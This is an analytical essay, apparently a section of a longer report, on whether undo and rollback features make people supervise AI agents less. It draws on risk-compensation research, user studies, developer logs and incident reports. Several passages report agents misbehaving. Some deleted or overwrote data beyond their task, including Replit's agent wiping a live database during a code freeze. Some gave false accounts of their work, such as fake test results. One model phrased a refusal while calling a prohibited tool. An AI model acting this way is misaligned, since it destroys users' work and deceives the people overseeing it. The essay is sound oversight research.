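Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The people in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, although the helmet could not protect them from a bad outcome and they thought of it only as a mount for the tracker. If this held generally, a restore button for files might make someone more willing to let an agent send email, which the button could not undo.

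Results from actual cycling give little reason to expect that. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) lists one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't. It also cites a meta-analysis that found fewer injuries among helmet wearers and limited evidence of any negative effect.

Arithmetic may explain why people can cancel the benefit of better brakes more easily than that of seat belts. If a measure prevents a share *s* of the harm, people have to run 1/(1 − *s*) times as much risk to cancel it. Evans mentions a prediction that fitting anti-lock brakes to every German car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Vrolix says that wearing a belt in the front seat cuts the risk of death by 40 to 50%. The undo rows use invented success rates and assume that all mistakes do equal harm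 and that restores take no time or effort.

| Measure | Harm prevented if behaviour stays the same | Extra risk needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | 10–15% | 11–18% |
| Front seat belts | 40–50% | 67–100% |
| Undo that works half the time | 50% | 100% |
| Undo that works four times in five | 80% | 400% |

A driver could easily become 15% more dangerous without noticing, but becoming twice as dangerous would take a more deliberate change in behavior. If people responded to undo as mildly as most drivers respond to seat belts, even a fairly unreliable undo feature would leave them better off.

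### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. As Vrolix summarises them, people must be able to see the measure, it must affect them noticeably, and they must have both a motive to change their behaviour and the freedom to do so. If any of these is missing, compensation is unlikely.

Users have to see an undo button to use it, and vendors advertise it. A hosting company's unannounced nightly backup can save the data just as well, but users who don't know about it have no reason to take more risks, just as a driver who doesn't know how good her brakes are has no reason to speed.

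Undo is less certain to have a noticeable effect. Drivers notice better brakes every time they stop, but undo changes nothing about an agent's work until something goes wrong. A programmer who rewinds a few bad edits each day notices the benefit. The owner of a customer database, however, may never have restored it, and her sense of safety comes mostly from the vendor's promises. Those promises can be enough to meet Hedlund's condition, which includes any change in how risky an activity seems.

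The motive comes from approval fatigue. Undo doesn't create it, but it gives people a respectable reason to switch the prompts off.

Any agent tool that offers auto-approval leaves users free to change how closely they supervise the agent. Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers, too, need an opportunity to compensate as well as a motive. Opportunity is also the easiest condition for an operator to remove. An operator can block auto-approval for the live database, so that users can't switch it on even if a restore button makes them want to.

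All four conditions can therefore hold for undo, but they don't determine how much people will compensate. According to Vrolix, Elvik suggested that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than for measures that limit injuries, such as airbags. Drivers get immediate feedback from brakes but not from airbags. Undo limits damage after a mistake, so on this view it should cause less compensation than a tool that prevents mistakes.

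The evidence on airbags is mixed, however. In American insurance data from 1989 to 1993, injury claims for models newly equipped with airbags rose relative to other cars in two of four year-to-year comparisons and didn't change in the other two. Unlike an airbag, undo can also be tested safely on something small, which gives people the kind of feedback that drivers get from brakes.

### Closer comparisons: cruise control and insurance

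Someone supervising an agent is more like a driver who has handed over part of the driving than like one with good brakes. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Early systems couldn't detect stationary objects, so the driver had to take over when approaching a queue. In a 1995 simulator study that Vrolix describes, drivers using the system reacted too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it, even though they knew its limits. In another study, four of twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed, although their speeds and following distances had been no different from those of people driving manually.

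These drivers had stopped paying close attention rather than become more daring, and knowing about the limitation didn't help them recognise when it mattered. Similarly, someone who read in a vendor's documentation three months ago that a rollback leaves the database alone may not recognise when that matters. A test that measured only driving speed would have missed the drivers' inattention, and researchers who count only the permissions people grant could likewise miss a decline in how carefully people check the results.

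Insurance is the other close comparison because, like undo, it reduces the harm from a loss after it has happened. Economists distinguish two ways insurance can change behaviour: people may take fewer precautions before a loss, and they may claim more readily after one. With undo, the equivalents are reviewing less before the agent acts and restoring more often over small mistakes. The drop in review is the worrying effect. More frequent restores can be healthy, since each one tests the backup.

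Insurers can limit that drop by charging a customer more after a claim, leaving part of each loss with the customer, or refusing to cover a company that hasn't tested its backups. A restore button usually has no such conditions. But an owner who relies on her own backup still bears any loss it fails to repair, so she has more reason to be careful than someone whose insurer would pay.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

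A driver gets feedback on her brakes hundreds of times a day. Undo gives feedback too, but mostly on the easy cases. Someone who deletes a paragraph and presses undo sees the words come back at once. After a month of undoing an agent's file edits, she has good evidence that undo works on file edits, but none about whether it would restore the database. She might naturally assume it would, particularly if the same button seems to cover both.

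Drivers don't test their own airbags, but the manufacturer has crash-tested other cars of the same model. A company's recovery arrangements are often unique to it, so even thorough testing of the restore feature by the vendor doesn't show whether that company could recover its data. A company that hasn't tested its own recovery may find out whether it works only after losing data.

Undo also differs from seat belts in who bears the harm. A reckless driver can die in a crash, which gives her a strong reason to stay cautious however good the car is. An employee who gives an agent broad access to a customer database risks some trouble at work. The customers may lose more, and undo does little to protect them, just as seat belts do little to protect pedestrians. This is a reason to expect more risk compensation with undo than with seat belts.

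The most important difference may be how far people can change their behaviour. Fear, traffic and the police limit how much more dangerously someone can drive, which is partly why drivers don't offset the whole benefit of a seat belt. An agent's user faces no comparable limit. If she has been catching four in five mistakes by reviewing every change, she can turn on auto-approval with one click and let through five times as many mistakes as before. This is the 400% increase in the table, and it is enough to cancel the benefit of an undo feature that works four times in five.

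## Experiments on people and models

A limited search of research papers found no experiment that gave an undo feature to some people, withheld it from others and compared how much they delegated or how carefully they checked. Researchers in Munich were able to make this kind of comparison for anti-lock brakes by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without them. For undo, the nearest studies vary the task or the kind of mistake the agent makes, so each tests only one step in the argument.

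### Which actions people want to approve

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, compared tasks that differed in how easily someone could reverse them. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands, edit files and send messages. They all did the same five tasks in the same order, using made-up documents and a test email account. After each task they gave ratings from 1 to 5, with these averages:

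| Task | Trust in the agent | Supervision it required | Wish to approve actions first | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.05 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 2.60 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check coursework before submission | 3.80 | 2.35 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

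Pochampally and colleagues classed the email and the coursework check as irreversible and the other three tasks as reversible. The students wanted to approve the email much more than any other task, and each difference was statistically significant. The coursework check had the highest stakes but got the lowest approval score, probably because the agent only named the file to hand in, so the student could look at it before submitting anything.

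This pattern fits the claim that people demand less approval when they can reverse an action, but the email task differed from the others in more than reversibility. The email went to another person, the task always came second, and OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft. The students also rated the agent's success lower on this task, at an average of 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 on the others, which could explain some of the lost trust. Pochampally and colleagues say their design can't isolate the cause. They call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to outsiders separately while keeping the stakes constant.

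The ratings for supervision and for checking the result did not differ significantly between tasks. Students who were fairly happy to let the agent plan a schedule without asking still somewhat wanted to look at the schedule afterwards. If undo worked the same way, it would reduce prompts but leave the final check in place, which post-facto validation needs. But twenty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and people who want to check a result may not do it.

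In many sessions, students accepted that the agent had done the job well but regretted that it had acted without permission, a reaction for which Pochampally and colleagues coined the term "delegation regret". After the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have stopped first.

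Even a perfect undo feature wouldn't remove this regret. In the scheduling task, the agent saved a file without mentioning it, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. The file was easy to delete, but the students minded that the agent hadn't told them. People who feel this way may refuse to widen an agent's permissions however good its undo feature is, which would limit risk compensation. But the feeling may fade with practice. These students were new to agents, whereas users of Anthropic's coding agent approve more than nine in ten of its prompts.

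### Trusting an AI and still checking it

The worry about undo assumes that a restore button makes people feel safe and that people who feel safe stop checking. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) offers some evidence on the second assumption. The researchers recruited 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computer science students. Each participant watched seven short videos of everyday activities, answered a question about the order of events and then saw an answer presented as an AI's. Participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and said whether, for a similar video in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task completely.

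In the 392 trials, participants chose verification 58.7% of the time, rejection 29.1% and full delegation 12.2%. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of a more hands-off choice were about 15 times as high. That would raise a 10% chance of full delegation to about 62%. Yet participants usually kept some control even when they trusted the system. They rated their trust at 3 or 4 in 217 trials, and chose to verify or reject in 172 of those (79.3%). Even at the top rating, they chose to verify in 37 of 64 trials.

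Because of this gap, a survey showing that people trust an agent more once it has an undo button wouldn't show that they check it less. Undo could also increase delegation without raising trust, since it gives people a reason to delegate to an agent they don't trust. In this study, which had no undo, participants chose full delegation in only 3 of the 175 trials in which their trust was low. If an undo button increased full delegation in such low-trust trials, greater trust in the agent could hardly explain the increase.

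Participants also delegated more as the session went on. The odds of a more hands-off choice rose by about 22% with each new task, so by the seventh task they were roughly three times as high as at the first. Trust showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether learning, growing comfort with the AI or fatigue caused the increase, and the 22% estimate is imprecise.

Half the participants also saw an editable diagram of how the AI had interpreted the video. They were more willing to delegate than people who saw only text, but their delegation didn't match their trust any better. Critics of undo similarly predict that a feature meant to give people more control will lead them to use less of it. The result is weak evidence for their view because only 28 people saw the diagram and the researchers filled the groups by quota rather than purely at random.

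These choices had no consequences. Participants who said they would verify spent no time doing so, and those who delegated lost nothing if the AI was wrong. People would probably choose verification less often if they had to do it.

### What people check when nothing looks wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another wouldn't use the AI's output directly for high-priority work but accepted it more readily when little was at stake.

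By these accounts, undo should reduce oversight because it lowers, or seems to lower, the stakes of a mistake. This is the most direct support in these studies for the idea that undo leads to less checking, but it relies on a dozen people's memories of their own habits.

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people with some knowledge of Python supervised a coding agent through six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks caught in two others, and contained an error that the checks missed in the remaining two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

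Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did much better when a failed check exposed the error.

When participants handed over their code, a perfect undo feature would not have helped with the 43 missed errors, because people don't restore work they believe is correct. In the earlier cost model, the chance *r* that undo works after a mistake would have been at most 39% at that point. It could rise later if someone found the error while a good backup still existed. The experiment didn't vary the stakes, so it can't confirm what the interviewees said about them.

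Seeing the agent fail seems to have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it may be unreliable. If the effect is real, an owner whose restore has just failed might watch her agent closely on the next job, then relax if that job goes well.

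### Do language models compensate for safeguards?

An agent might also take more risks once it learns of a safeguard. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 biases found in people, including risk compensation, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). They asked each model to imagine being a manager, such as one deciding whether to start the final phase of a drug trial. The risk compensation test described a risky option and the personal risk attached to it, and the model gave the probability that it would go ahead. A second version added that the organisation had introduced a regulation that reduced the risk.

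If *a* is the model's answer without the regulation and *b* its answer with it, the score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A positive score means the model took more risk once the safeguard existed. GPT-4o, then among the most capable models, averaged 0.29, about what a model would score by going from 50% to 70%. It scored 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Random answers averaged about zero.

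GPT-4o became more willing to take the risk, but it is doubtful whether this was a bias. In the story, the regulation did reduce the risk, and a manager has good reason to prefer an option that has become safer. The response would be a mistake only if it was larger than the fall in risk justified, which the test could not measure. The models also had no tools or undo feature, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A limited search found no newer test of risk compensation in language models.

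A model's statements about risk are also a poor guide to its actions as an agent. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that models recognised dangerous commands more than 98% of the time when asked directly, but avoided the danger in fewer than 26% of tests when acting as agents. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reported cases in which a model worded its reply as a refusal while calling a prohibited tool.

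An agent's instructions can change how it handles risk, though. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that agents allowed to quit a task became substantially safer when instructions about quitting were added. Telling an agent about a snapshot might also change its behaviour, but it isn't clear how. The agent might act more boldly, or it might take the mention of a backup as a sign that the data is worth protecting.

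### Agents with a rollback tool

Some studies from 2026 compare agents with and without a rollback tool, which is close to the experiment that is missing for people. However, their main results are about whether the agent finishes its task, not whether it takes more risks.

*AgentRewind* tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering assignments. The model completed 62.2% of them when it could only continue from its current state and 87.8% when it could return to an earlier checkpoint. The researchers also measured how far each run got through a checklist of requirements, but their main results don't include a count of destructive commands.

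In one example from the study, the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomy files and catalogue some test files without changing them. In both runs, one with the rewind tool and one without, it started the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote six of the test files. With the tool, it went back to just before the mistake and finished the job. Without it, the model tried to recreate the files and got their contents wrong. A single pair of runs can't show whether the tool makes such mistakes more common.

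The same study also tested incomplete versions of rewind, and some did worse than no rewind. When the system returned the agent's record of its work to an earlier point but left the files as they were, the record no longer matched the files, and the success rate fell to 43.9%. Restoring both but discarding the agent's notes on the failed attempt gave a success rate of 51.2%, perhaps because the agent repeated its mistakes. Partial undo probably did worse than none here because it confused the agent, not because the agent took more risks.

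Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tested a system in which the agent can ask for a rollback but a separate call to the model decides whether to grant it. They tested it on simulated household chores, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. Depending on the model, the system raised average success by 3 to 6.6 percentage points over the best alternative.

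Yu and colleagues also found that, on the science tasks, the agent took an average of 42.4 steps with the full system and 36.5 when it could reflect on its mistakes but not roll back. The agent may have taken more steps because it explored more boldly, or only because it had to redo work after each rollback. Even if it did explore more boldly, we could infer little about risk, because most of these tasks take place in simulated worlds where a reckless action does little more than waste time.

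### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The missing experiment would give people the same jobs under three conditions: no undo, an undo feature that restores everything, and one that looks identical but restores only part. Participants could supervise an agent that tidies a mock customer database and sends invoices from it. Each person should be randomly assigned to only one condition, because someone who has seen a restore fail would be warier of the next one. The researchers should script the agent's mistakes so that every group faces the same ones.

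The partial version could restore the project's files but not the database, with a help page that explains the limit. Another version could restore the database after the agent had sent wrong invoices, which would break Waghmare and Sufi's requirement that no outsider has received or acted on the changed data. Both undo groups see the same thing until someone opens the help page or tries a restore, so they should behave alike until then.

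The set-up should also meet Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, because otherwise a finding of no effect would be weak evidence. Participants would try the button once on a small file, work to a deadline that gives them a reason to avoid prompts, and be free to switch the prompts off. They would earn money for each finished job and lose some for each mistake that remained. A second version could test for moral hazard by making another participant bear the losses.

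The researchers would then record three things:

- **Permissions granted.** They should count switching off prompts separately from giving the agent new access, such as to the email account, because undo does more to justify the first than the second.
- **Checks made.** These include opening the list of changes, looking up customer records and reading an invoice before it goes out. Chiatti and colleagues propose logging such actions as people work, along with what they hand over and when they take back control.
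- **Net loss.** This is the damage that remains at the end, plus the cost of restores and the participant's time, minus the value of the finished work.

Researchers could also ask participants what they think the undo button restores. Asking might prompt people to read the help page, so only some of them should get the question before they start. After a failure, the researchers could ask two questions from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), about how the user recovered and how likely they are to delegate similar tasks again.

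Because the mistakes are scripted, the researchers could also calculate what the group without undo would have lost if its members had behaved the same way with a working restore. The following figures are invented and are based on ten mistakes that cost $100 each.

| Condition | Stopped by review | Noticed later | Restored | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No undo | 6 | 2 | 0 | $400 |
| Complete undo | 4 | 3 | 3 | $300 |
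| Partial undo | 4 | 3 | 1 | $500 |
| Calculated: behaviour of the no-undo group, with complete undo | 6 | 2 | 2 | $200 |

Complete undo would have saved $200 if people had kept reviewing as before. It saved only $100, so less careful review eliminated half the benefit. Reviewing less carefully could still be worthwhile if people with undo finished at least $100 worth of extra work. Partial undo left people $100 worse off than no undo, before counting any extra work.

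The researchers couldn't do this calculation with a live agent, because the agent's mistakes would depend on what each participant let it do. They would need a fourth group whose members had a backup but didn't know about it, much as the American government researchers hid anti-lock brakes from their drivers. Comparing that group with people who knew about their backup would show the effect of knowing about the backup.

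The experiment would need far more people than the 20 to 56 in the studies above. Suppose 30% of people without undo switch off prompts, compared with 45% of people with it. The researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Testing the agents themselves would be cheaper. Researchers could run one model hundreds of times on the same jobs, telling it that there is no backup, a partial backup or a complete one. If the versions with undo include an extra tool, the version without undo should include a harmless one, such as a notepad, because adding any tool might change what the model does. They should log every destructive command the agent attempts, including those the system blocks, and whether it looked at the data first. They should compare the runs only up to the first rollback, because an agent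 that can start again will issue more commands even if it is no more reckless.

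## Records of how people set permissions and what happened

No experiment has tested undo itself, so the next best evidence is records of people using agents on their own work. Some are public accounts of things that went wrong, and others are figures that developers publish from their logs. These records show a good deal about how people supervise agents and how accidents end, but much less about whether undo affected either.

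### 290 reports of misused files

Zhong and colleagues, who built YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of them (205) were issues on GitHub, where users report problems to a program's developers. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of software vulnerabilities. The 290 reports covered 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

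Of these 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. The figures on consequences come from the first two groups, and the figures on causes come from all 290. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and then had an agent label the full set. They compared its labels with their own on those 100 and reviewed its output manually.

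Agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of the cases that caused harm, deleted files in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42% of the harmful cases, the damage reached beyond the project's folder, where a checkpoint of the project alone would not help.

| Outcome | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Easy to recover, for example with a Git command | 31% |
| Recoverable with substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
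| Unrecoverable, with part of the data lost | 17% |
| Unrecoverable, with all of the data lost | 23% |

Forty percent of these cases were unrecoverable, and 29% took substantial effort to recover. The argument for skipping review depends on restores being both possible and easy.

In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as fake test results or made-up recovery steps. An agent that hasn't noticed the damage has no reason to undo it, which is a problem for systems that let the agent decide when to roll back. YoloFS tries to solve this by showing the agent which files each command changed.

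Users were better at noticing the harm. In cases where it was clear whether they had noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed. Those who never noticed had typically had their passwords silently copied in an attack that only a security researcher spotted.

### Why the reports can't give a failure rate for undo

Zhong and colleagues recorded whether people could get their data back, not whether they had an undo feature or tried to use it, so the 40% cannot be read as the chance that undo fails. Some users lost work they had not yet saved in Git, and others lost personal files that had no backup.

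The reports are also a skewed sample of accidents. Someone who loses a week's work is likely to complain in public, while someone who presses restore and has the files back in ten seconds will probably just carry on. Suppose an unrecoverable accident is *m* times as likely to appear in a public report as a recoverable one. If 40% of reported accidents are unrecoverable, the share among all accidents is

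0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*m*)

This gives 40% if *m* is 1, 10% if it is 6, and about 3% if it is 20. The company in the earlier cost model could skip review only if undo worked 98.9% of the time, which would require an *m* of around 60. Nobody knows the real value. It could be below 1, because people can't report or repair damage they never discover.

The figure for users who noticed immediately probably has the same problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people supervising a coding agent fixed only 39% of the errors that the automatic checks had missed. Some of the gap exists because a subtle bug is harder to spot than an empty folder, but people also rarely write a public report unless they have noticed something.

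*Babysitting AI Agents* tests more directly how well public complaints reflect experience. Its researchers, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, gathered 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted these failures into 23 kinds. They then gave 73 experienced users written examples of some of these failures and asked whether the same had happened to them.

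How often a kind of failure came up on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Participants' unaided memories were no better a guide to what they had experienced. Before seeing the examples, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this type, and together they covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Only 14 to 17 people judged each kind of failure, so the ranking by experience is rough, and a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

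The Reddit data contained 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, about 4% of the 6,623 failures found. For the same reasons, that percentage can't be used as a rate. Survey participants considered this kind of failure both serious and hard to notice. Across all 23 kinds, they expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice. These were opinions about written examples, but if they are right, people will often be slow to undo serious failures.

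### Approval fatigue as the rival explanation

In 80 of the 290 reports, one cause was that the user had set the agent to act without asking. If undo makes people less careful, some of those users may have turned off approval prompts because they trusted a checkpoint or backup. Zhong and colleagues instead blame approval fatigue, since a single session can bring hundreds of prompts containing very little information for the user.

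In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command, which would have let it use that command on any other file without asking. A short command can be just as hard to judge, because approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but allows whatever code the file contains to run. Permission prompts that gave the user too little information contributed to 31 reports.

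People also tire of other safeguards. Some products run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files those commands can reach, and ask to rerun a command outside it when something fails. After enough of these requests, some users disable the sandbox. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection because it got in the way of clearing out duplicate files, a reason unrelated to undo. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

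Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes approval fatigue. It reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Like the 97% that Anthropic has reported elsewhere, this rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

The fatigue explanation is plausible, but the 290 reports don't test it against the alternative. The researchers sorted the user's part in each failure into two categories, auto-approval and uninformative prompts. They had no category for reliance on an undo feature, so the study would not have counted users who relied on one. People filing reports also didn't have to explain why a user had changed a setting. A person who writes "I had YOLO mode on" may have been tired of prompts, confident in a backup, or both.

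In complaints on Reddit, *Babysitting AI Agents* found 276 cases in which an agent should have asked and only 81 in which it asked when it should have gone ahead. This is weak evidence against prompt fatigue, because the study looked for poor decisions by the agent and excluded general complaints about a product's design. Prompts that appear because of the product's settings would mostly fall outside its count. People also rated unnecessary questions as one of the least serious failures, so they may put up with them, or switch them off, without posting about it.

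### What developers' logs show

Logs avoid some of these problems because they include sessions where nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

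Anthropic suggests two reasons for the increase. People may come to trust the agent as they use it, or they may take a while to change a default setting that requires approval for each action. Another possible reason is that people who stay for 750 sessions were bolder from the start.

The increase is weak evidence about the effect of undo. Anthropic announced checkpoints for Claude Code in September 2025, so almost everyone in this group could use them from about the time they joined, and there are no similar users without checkpoints to compare them with. Undo could still explain part of the increase if people discovered the feature gradually or came to rely on it after a few successful restores, but the published figures don't measure either.

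More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. If so, counting auto-approvals alone would exaggerate how much supervision people give up.

But people don't always interrupt an agent to prevent damage. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder jobs. An interruption prevents damage only if the person is watching and reacts before the command finishes.

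The length of these turns helps explain why step-by-step approval is tiresome. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user message set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four such exchanges, or roughly 40 actions. Many of these only read files and need no approval, so there would be fewer prompts than actions. People who knew more about the subject of the task got about 12 actions per message, compared with 5 for novices. With manual approval on, they would therefore see more prompts per message and have more reason to turn it off.

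Figures from businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models fit this account. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks are hardly easier to undo, so that is unlikely to explain the drop. Anthropic thinks approving each step becomes impractical as tasks involve more steps, and that experienced users, who give agents more independence, may bring more of the complex tasks.

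In the best available estimate, which comes from the same data, 0.8% of 998,481 sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the sampled actions came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved, though Anthropic warns that its method tends to overestimate human involvement.

If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible were spread evenly across runs, a run of 40 actions would have a 27% chance of containing at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, so many runs contain none and some contain several.

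The 0.8% figure also depends on a language model's judgement of each action from its context. The model could classify sending an email as irreversible, but the context often wouldn't have shown whether a deleted file had a backup. Some actions in the sample may also have been tests with no real effects. The figure is therefore closer to the share of actions that are irreversible by nature than to the share that a particular company couldn't reverse.

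The share of actions that looked irreversible was 0.8%, while 40% of reported accidents were unrecoverable. The figures differ because the first covers everything agents do, most of it harmless, and the second covers only reported accidents, which are a skewed sample. Neither figure measures the chance of recovering from a mistake, which the argument for skipping review depends on.

Developers' decisions provide clearer evidence that the ability to review and reverse changes leads to looser permissions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without this check, partly because users can review those edits in version control software such as Git. This permission is built into the product, so it applies whether or not undo reassures the user, and a study of how users change their settings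 would miss it.

### How often people use undo

Few developers publish figures on how often people restore anything. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes agent, comes closest, writing in *Checkpoints and /rollback* that "most users never use /rollback", the command that restores files from a checkpoint. It gives this as one of two reasons for leaving checkpoints off by default since version 2. The other is that checkpoints take up a lot of storage over time.

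Nous Research gives no number. Someone might never roll back because they have had no serious accident, don't know about the command, or use Git instead. A user who knows about the command but has never tried it has not tested their belief about what it would restore.

Hermes leaves checkpoints off by default, so a user who hears about them and lets it work unsupervised will have nothing to restore unless they also turned checkpoints on. Even then, Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project by default and deletes older ones, so the one in ten users who notice the damage late may find that Hermes has already discarded the copy they need.

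Some people undo an agent's work with older tools. One participant in *Babysitting AI Agents* described an agent that had changed more than it should have. They used Git to list the changes, discarded them all and did the job by hand. They rated the failure as only slightly serious and were still somewhat likely to delegate such a task again. But from then on, they made a habit of reading the changes before saving them to the project's history.

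Survey participants who had experienced a failure tended to favor rewriting the agent's instructions or checking its work more, while those who were only imagining the failure were more likely to propose restricting its permissions. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who considered it plausible but had never experienced it. Their willingness to delegate again was also 0.87 points higher.

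One explanation is that they had recovered without much trouble and learned that such failures are manageable. Another is that people who are comfortable delegating do more of it and so run into more failures. The lesson in the first explanation would be a reasonable one to draw from experience, but it could also mislead people about failures that Git can't reverse.

### Data that would separate the two causes

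Developers could learn much more from the logs they already keep. For each user, they would need to know how many prompts appeared, whether undo was available and the user knew about it, and when the user turned on auto-approval. The invented figures below show the share of users in each of four groups who turn on auto-approval.

| | Few prompts | Many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **No undo** | 10% | 40% |
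| **Undo** | 12% | 60% |

Both undo and fatigue matter in this example, since the table's two rows differ (the effect of undo) and so do its two columns (the effect of fatigue). But undo adds only 2 percentage points when there are few prompts, compared with 20 when there are many. Undo would then mostly serve as a justification for people who were already fed up, and cutting the number of prompts would remove most of its effect.

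To fill in such a table fairly, a developer would have to vary prompts and undo separately, ideally at random. Comparing the months before and after the release of an undo feature could mislead, because agents keep improving. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released checkpoints in the middle of that period, but better models alone could have produced the whole change.

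The timing of individual decisions would provide another clue. If fatigue is the reason, people should turn on auto-approval in the middle of a session, after a burst of prompts that they approved faster and faster. If undo is the reason, they should do it soon after reading about checkpoints or after a successful restore. They should also do it more often when they have just saved all their work in Git than when the project contains unsaved changes, a difference that fatigue wouldn't explain.

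A change to Hermes could also provide a test. In version 2, its developers turned checkpoints off by default, which left many users with the same prompts as before but no automatic backup. If undo had been encouraging people to use auto-approval, then auto-approval should have fallen among users who knew about the change and left checkpoints off. Users who didn't know about it would be a useful comparison group, because they had lost the backups but still believed they had them.

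## Incidents in which people or agents were wrong about recovery

Logs and collected reports can be used to count accidents, but they rarely record what anyone believed about recovery at the time. More is known about a few accidents because the user wrote about them publicly and the company involved replied. In the two best-documented cases, the user believed for hours or days that data was gone when it wasn't.

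In these cases, a command that both sides publish or a restore that both confirm is strong evidence. An angry post from one side is weaker, and the agent's explanation of its own actions is weaker still. When a user demands to know why an agent deleted something, the model writes an answer that fits the conversation so far, including the accusation. That answer may be right, but it would sound just as convincing if it were wrong.

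### Replit and the "impossible" rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. After he declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces his posts, the command deleted records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

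Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted live data and said this was unacceptable. Other details come only from Lemkin. The Stack (2025) noted that he hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and called "production" a rather grand word for a quickly built test project.

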